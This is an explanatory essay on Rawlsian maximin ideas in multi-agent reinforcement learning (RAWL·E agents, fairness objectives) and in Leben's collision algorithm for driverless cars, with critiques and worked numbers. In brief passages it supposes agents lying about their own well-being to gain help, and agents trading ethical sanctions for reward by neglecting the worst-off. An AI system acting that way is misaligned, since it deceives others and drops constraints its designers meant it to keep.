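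The average journey took 19.98 time steps with Cha, compared with 22.65 with Silk, an earlier framework that relies partly on a central authority, and 24.53 with traffic lights that respond to arriving cars. This is good evidence that cars in this simulation can manage without central control, but it does not show that guilt made their journeys shorter, because the systems differ in other ways too.

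### When the minimum does not change

Suppose three agents have well-being of 2, 2 and 9, and the best-off gives one unit to one of the others, leaving 3, 2 and 8. The minimum is still 2, so a RAWL·E agent gets no positive sanction for helping. It would get one only for a second gift, to the agent that still has 2. Leximin would favour even the first gift, because it raises the second-lowest value. Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that a principle may fail to favour one action over another.

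In *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) tested four principles separately and in combination. Egoistic agents learned only from ordinary rewards. Other agents also got a sanction for changing total well-being, minimum well-being or inequality. Agents that combined the principles used the average of these sanctions. In the example above, the gift reduces inequality but leaves the total and the minimum unchanged, so these agents would get a third of the full positive sanction.

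The agents again collected berries, but each could pick only one colour, and some colours were more common. Each society went through 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps:

| Agents' principle | Fewest berries for any agent | Total berries | Inequality | Length of episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 2.06 | 69.12 | 0.43 | 95.08 |
| Maximum total | 1.96 | 77.14 | 0.48 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 2.09 | 79.51 | 0.42 | 106.20 |
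| Equality | 3.23 | 65.82 | 0.38 | 94.83 |
| Combination | 2.81 | 78.64 | 0.37 | 106.85 |

The agents trained to help the worst-off barely did better for them than egoists did. Surprisingly, they had the highest total, while agents trained for equality had the highest minimum. This may be because many more of an agent's actions change inequality than change the minimum, so agents trained for equality get feedback more often. Woodgate and Ajmeri call their results preliminary and give no standard deviations, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, the results agree with the earlier experiments, in which RAWL·E did not significantly raise the smallest number of berries any agent ate.

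### Seeing who needs help

RAWL·E agents can see every other agent's well-being. Few real agents could, and Woodgate and Ajmeri leave inferring others' well-being from local information to future work. Cha's cars need to know each other's costs, and Mashayekhi and colleagues say a designer must build this information in or have the agents communicate it.

If agents report their own well-being, they have a reason to lie. A car that exaggerated its delay could make others give way, and an agent that hid its berries could get more of them. Mashayekhi and colleagues assume that cars pass on their experience truthfully, so their study does not cover false information.

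Even accurate information about need does not show how the need arose. An agent that uses fictitious play records how each partner has behaved, but a RAWL·E agent observes only its own situation and the others' current well-being. It would throw berries both to an agent with a poor plot and to one that refused to look for food. The experiments do not show how much this matters, because all the agents in a society followed the same principle. Woodgate and Ajmeri plan to test mixed societies.

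### Several agents helping at once

Suppose Cleo has one berry and three other agents have three each. If one of them gives Cleo a berry, the minimum rises from 1 to 2. If all three give her a berry at once, Cleo has four and the others have two each. The minimum is still 2, so the two extra gifts did not raise it further. But if each agent compares the minimum before and after the whole step, all three receive a positive sanction, and so would an agent that gave nothing.

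RAWL·E agents act one after another in a random order, which reduces this problem if each sees what the earlier ones have done. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) also has agents choose in turn, so each can account for the actions already chosen. Its method gives less weight to agents with higher expected returns (the total reward an agent collects over time). As the parameter α grows without limit, its objective becomes the lowest expected return, averaged over the possible starting situations.

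*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a similar objective, but it averages each agent's expected return over all starting situations before maximising the lowest. The order can change which policy is chosen. If there are two equally likely starting situations, one policy might give Ann 4 and Ben 0 in the first and the reverse in the second, while another always gives each of them 1. Averaging first gives the alternating policy a score of 2 and the equal policy a score of 1. Taking the minimum in each situation first lowers the alternating policy's score to 0, so the equal policy is chosen instead. The choice of order is another version of the dispute about whether to judge fairness before or after a lottery.

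The same paper describes a generalised Gini function, which sorts the agents' expected returns and gives the largest weights to the lowest ones. If every agent's return has some weight, helping the second-worst-off agent raises the function's value even when the minimum stays the same.

### Taking turns

An objective that covers a whole run can also make agents share unpleasant work. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), an automated researcher rewrites the instructions for a model that programs a group of agents. The agents collect apples, and some have to clean. When the objective is maximin, the instructions forbid permanent cleaning roles and warn against a result in which eight agents earn 200 each and two lose 100 each.

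The recommended formula has an agent clean when

(agent's number + completed shifts) mod (number of agents) < number of cleaners

With ten agents numbered 0 to 9 and two cleaners, agents 0 and 1 clean first, then 9 and 0, then 8 and 9. Each cleans for two shifts out of ten. If changing roles did not reduce rewards, every agent would earn 140 instead of 200 or −100, and the total would stay the same. RAWL·E's ethics module could penalise a cleaning shift if the cleaner was worst off and lost well-being, although the network might learn that the rotation increases reward in the long run.

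### From berries to real decisions

Woodgate and colleagues acknowledge that the simplicity of their simulated worlds limits what the results show about the real world. They also point out that a single reward lets an agent trade ethical aims against its other aims. A RAWL·E agent loses 0.4 for a negative sanction but gains 0.8 from eating, so it may still increase its total reward by neglecting the worst-off. They suggest adding explicit rules against unethical outcomes, much as lexicographic preferences protect rules that a machine must not trade away.

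In *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of her doctoral research, Woodgate (2025) plans to study which principles suit which situations. She warns that a machine with one moral doctrine may impose it on people who reject it, and cites Rawls on the variety of reasonable beliefs. She therefore wants agents to consider the beliefs and preferences of the people their decisions affect. A simulation cannot simply display these to every agent the way it can display the number of berries in a bag.

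## A maximin rule for vehicle collisions

A driverless car may be unable to avoid a collision but still have time to choose whom to endanger. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a maximin rule for such cases in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) and revised it in his book *Ethics for Robots* (2019). RAWL·E agents learn from rewards to help the worst-off, but Leben wants a car to follow fixed steps, so that people can check the reasons for its decision.

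### How the rule works

The car starts with a list of the people at risk, the actions open to it, and each person's chance of survival under each action. It then does the following:

1. Find the lowest survival chance under each action.
2. Choose the action whose lowest chance is highest.
3. If actions tie, set the tied chances aside and compare the next-lowest ones.
4. If nothing is left to compare, choose at random.

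*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, applies these steps to a car with one passenger and four pedestrians in its path. If the car brakes, it still hits the pedestrians, and each has a 0.05 chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 0.01 chance. In either case, everyone else has a 0.99 chance. The rule selects braking because the lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves. On average, about 1.2 of the five people would survive if the car braked and about 4 if it swerved. If the passenger's chance in a crash were 0.05 and the pedestrians' 0.01, the car would swerve. The decision therefore depends on a difference of 0.04, which crash data might be too rough to establish.

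In his book, Leben gives each person a score for risk of harm. The car estimates this score from the speed and angle of impact, the person's age and size, and how well their vehicle protects them. Suppose hitting a cyclist carries a risk of 10 for the car's passenger and 80 for the cyclist. A utilitarian car would score that path 90, a car that protects only its passenger would score it 10, and Leben's would score it 80. Leben lets the car use age and size because they affect survival, but not race, religion or occupation. He predicts that a utilitarian rule would lead to fewer collisions overall and that his own might lead to fewer fatal ones. He suggests testing this in a simulation but does not report one.

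The scores could also guide a car in ordinary driving. Leben describes a map on which the destination attracts the car and obstacles repel it. An obstacle repels the car more strongly if hitting it would do more harm to the worst-off person. Leben accepts that in rare cases a strong enough attraction could overcome the repulsion. Similarly, the reward for eating can outweigh a RAWL·E agent's sanction.

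### Ties

Leben handles ties differently in the book than in the article. Suppose five people will die if the car continues and one will die if it swerves, with everyone else unharmed. The worst outcome, death, is the same under both actions. By Leben's account, his earlier version set aside every tied value at once. That leaves only unharmed people on each side, so the car chooses at random. Leximin instead sets aside one death on each side. Four deaths remain if the car continues and none if it swerves, so it swerves.

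Leben switched to leximin because the earlier version was indifferent between the payoffs (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2), although the first is better for one person and worse for nobody. But the new version considers how many people are harmed only when their harms are exactly equal. Suppose a car must hit either one person or five. If all six would have a 0.01 chance of surviving a collision, the car spares the five, but if that chance rises to 0.011 for each of the five, the car hits them instead.

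### Why self-interested people might accept it

Leben argues that self-interested people would choose this rule if they did not know which of the people at risk they would be. He accepts Harsanyi's view that such people should maximise expected value when they know the probabilities. In one of his examples, six people can have 10 units each, or one can have 120 while the other five get nothing. The unequal option has an expected value of 20, twice that of the equal one. But Leben uses a "thick" veil of ignorance that also hides how many people get each payoff. A chooser would know only that somebody gets nothing, which could mean five people or five million, so Leben thinks maximin is the safe choice.

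The thick veil is hard to reconcile with leximin, because applying leximin requires knowing how many people share the lowest value. Leben replies that equal suffering is worse when more people undergo it, whichever person one turns out to be. That is plausible, but a chooser behind the thick veil doesn't know the numbers and so can't act on it. The car has already counted the people in the road, so Leben also needs a reason to ignore that count when the harms are unequal.

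His other argument is that morality exists to solve problems of cooperation, and that maximin solves some that utilitarianism does not. For example, if T is 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one-sided defection has the highest total payoff, but maximin still selects mutual cooperation. This is a good reason to use maximin where everyone can gain by cooperating. In an unavoidable collision, though, protecting one person may endanger another, and the best rule for cooperation is not obviously the best rule for distributing that risk.

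### A small loss against large gains

The following numbers are illustrative:

| Action | Ann's chance | Ben's chance | Cleo's chance | Lowest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Swerve | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 2.19 |

Maximin and leximin both select braking, because its lowest survival probability is 0.30, compared with 0.29 for swerving. Maximizing the sum of the probabilities selects swerving, which would save 1.29 more people on average. Leben's rule lowers Ben's and Cleo's survival probabilities by 0.65 each to raise Ann's by 0.01. It would still select braking if a hundred more people were in Ben's position.

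Philosophical Disquisitions reports two replies from Leben to the charge that his rule gives counterintuitive results. He first replies that every moral rule does so if people apply it consistently. This is probably true, but it does not show that this result is acceptable. He also replies that the result might seem more reasonable to someone who did not know which person they would be. In this table, that person risks losing one percentage point for a possible gain of 65. Braking would give them a better average outcome only if they were more than 98% certain of being Ann.

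### Keeling's objections

Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that we have reason to reject Leben's answer.

**Rational people would not use maximin.** Keeling's argument relies on the Archimedean property, part of the standard theory of rational choice. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the property requires them to give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is small enough. Let A be a survival chance of 0.95, B a chance of 0.30 and C a chance of 0.29. Someone who follows maximin would keep B even if the gamble's chance of ending in C were one in a billion.

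A Rawlsian could reject the property. Daskal (2015) argues in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that a closely related assumption, the continuity axiom, is central to the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls. Rejecting the property is easier to defend if C is slavery than if C is a survival chance slightly below B. It is also harder for Leben to reject because he accepts expected value as the right rule when probabilities are known. His best reply is that the thick veil hides the chance of C, but that reply depends on whether he can justify hiding it.

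Keeling grants that survival is a primary good but doubts that a chance of survival is. If it is not, Leben's parties are choosing between gambles over a primary good. Leben could answer that everyone wants a lower risk of death, whatever else they want. He also uses survival chances as a practical measure of health, because large databases of fatal crashes exist. These points justify including survival chances in the calculation, but they do not show that the lowest chance should have absolute priority.

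**The rule should not choose at random between one person and many.** Keeling reads Leben's procedure for ties as leximin and points out that leximin saves the larger group if the car has complete information about everyone's chances. On this reading, Leben's rule chooses at random because the car lacks that information. Leben's book instead attributes the random choice to setting aside all tied values at once. His revised rule answers the objection when the chances are equal, but it still ignores group size when they differ slightly.

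### One emergency or a standing rule

The case in the table does not fit Rawls' three conditions for using the maximin rule well. The car has estimated the probabilities, and anyone would care about a rise from the guaranteed 0.30 to 0.95. Both the 0.29 chance that maximin avoids and the 0.30 chance that it guarantees are hard to accept.

Rawls also meant his principle for a society's basic institutions, whereas a collision is a single event. One could reply that a manufacturer chooses the rule in advance for all its cars, so the rule is more like a law than a driver's reaction. Leben points out that even a low crash rate can produce many crashes. The United States had about 30,000 fatal crashes a year when he wrote, so cars ten times safer would still have about 3,000, though only some of these would involve a moral dilemma.

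However, treating the choice as a standing rule does not necessarily support maximin. Suppose the emergency in the table happens many times and everyone is equally likely to be in Ann's, Ben's or Cleo's position. A rule of always braking gives each person a survival chance of 0.30. A rule of always swerving gives each person a chance of (0.29 + 0.95 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.73, so everyone would be safer under it.

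The case for priority is stronger if the same people are always in Ann's position. Cyclists, for instance, have less protection than passengers in every crash, and a rule that maximised the total might regularly expose them to more danger to benefit people in cars. Rawls' concern for the least advantaged class would apply more naturally to this pattern than to one collision. A regulator could compare the yearly risks of cyclists, pedestrians and passengers under different rules, instead of having each car identify the worst-off person in a fraction of a second.

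### Losses, life-years and helmets

Leben's book also changes what counts as being worst off. In one example, a person has a health level of 90 and five others have 5. One action would bring all six to 30, while another would raise the first person to 99 and the rest to 10. The first action gives the higher minimum, 30 instead of 10. But Leben favours the second because he compares changes in health, and the healthy person would lose 60 points under the first action while nobody would be harmed under the second. This version protects whoever would lose most, even if that person is better off than everyone else.

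The difference matters if the car considers how many years people have left to live. Suppose it must hit one of two people, one with 30 years left and the other with 5. The person it hits has a 0.1 chance of survival, and the other is certain to survive.

| Action | Younger person's expected years | Older person's expected years | Lowest level | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the younger person | 3 | 5 | 3 | 27 |
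| Hit the older person | 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The car hits the younger person if it maximises the lowest level, but the older one if it minimises the largest loss. Leben thinks people in the original position might favour those with more years left, but he hesitates to use life-years because the public would probably object to cars that weigh lives this way.

A rule based on survival chances also gives motorcyclists who wear helmets a reason to complain. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, it hits that one because they are more likely to survive. Leben notes that utilitarian rules face the same objection. He thinks it would be silly to stop wearing a helmet for this reason, since ordinary crashes are far more common than such dilemmas. He also denies that the car "targets" anyone, because its aim is to protect the person at greatest risk. His reply about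 incentives is convincing, but his reply about aims is less so, because the motorcyclist still faces a greater risk of being hit as a result of taking a sensible precaution.

### Modified rules

A designer could keep some of Leben's concern for the worst-off and avoid the result in the table, but each way of doing so has a drawback.

The car could treat survival chances within 0.05 of each other as tied. It would then ignore the gap between 0.29 and 0.30, compare the next-lowest chances and swerve. However, this rule can make its preferences circular. For example, three actions might have survival chances of (0.30, 0.30), (0.26, 0.50) and (0.22, 0.70). The second beats the first and the third beats the second, because in both cases the lowest chances count as tied. But the first beats the third, because 0.30 and 0.22 differ by more than 0.05.

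**Setting a fixed threshold.** The car could first try to keep everyone's survival chance above, say, 0.25, and then maximise the sum of those chances. This rule also selects swerving in the table, without creating a circle. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) suggests setting a danger threshold at the level of harm where severe injury reaches a certain probability. But a fixed threshold makes a tiny difference decisive if it crosses the threshold, and the car needs another rule when every action puts somebody below it.

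The car could add up the square roots of people's survival chances, so that a gain counts for more when someone's chance is low. Braking then scores about 1.64 and swerving 2.49. Unlike maximin, this rule doesn't give the worst-off person absolute protection. Suppose one person's chance would fall from 0.50 to 0.10 so that others' chances could rise from 0.90 to 0.91. Under a plain sum, 41 people with this small gain would outweigh the loss, while with square roots it would take 75. A designer can raise that number by giving low chances even more weight, but a large enough group will still outweigh the loss.

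**Drawing lots.** Leben's car chooses at random only as a last resort, but a lottery can do much better by his own measure. In the example with four pedestrians, suppose the car swerves with probability 0.49 and otherwise brakes. Before the draw, each of the five people has a survival chance of about 0.51, whereas the minimum under Leben's rule, which tells the car to brake, is 0.05. Since his payoffs are already probabilities, it is hard to see why the rule should ignore this improvement. However, only about 2.6 of the five would survive on average, compared with about 4 if the car always swerved. A lottery does not help with the earlier table, because any chance of swerving lowers Ann's survival chance below 0.30.

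### Later proposals

Engineers have also used "maximin" for a rule that ignores probability. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) defines it as minimising the greatest possible harm, however unlikely. Used alone, this rule would select a path that will probably break someone's leg over one with a tiny chance of killing someone, just as Harsanyi's traveller refuses to fly to Chicago. The paper therefore considers it alongside other principles, including equal treatment and the lowest average risk to all road users. Leben's rule is less extreme because it compares people's chances of survival, which a small risk of death barely lowers.

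*Automated Driving Without Ethics* draws a more egalitarian conclusion from Rawls, proposing that the people involved in an unavoidable collision should ideally face equal expected harm. Taken strictly, this would favour survival chances of (0.30, 0.30) over (0.40, 0.90), although both people would be safer with the second pair. Maximin avoids this mistake by choosing the second pair. The proposal also requires the car to keep following the traffic code when it endangers others, a restriction that cannot be derived from survival chances alone.

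Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, draw on Rawls' later concern with reasonable disagreement. They argue that proposals for distributing risk on the road, in everyday driving as well as in dilemmas, must address moral disagreement among reasonable people. They propose justifying the rules through public reason, using reasons that people with different views could accept. Supporters of Leben's rule would then have to persuade people who reject maximin, and they could not rely on the original position alone if those people also rejected its thick veil. Hölzer's *Enter Technico* (2025) continues the policy debate by approaching these dilemmas from a technical perspective.
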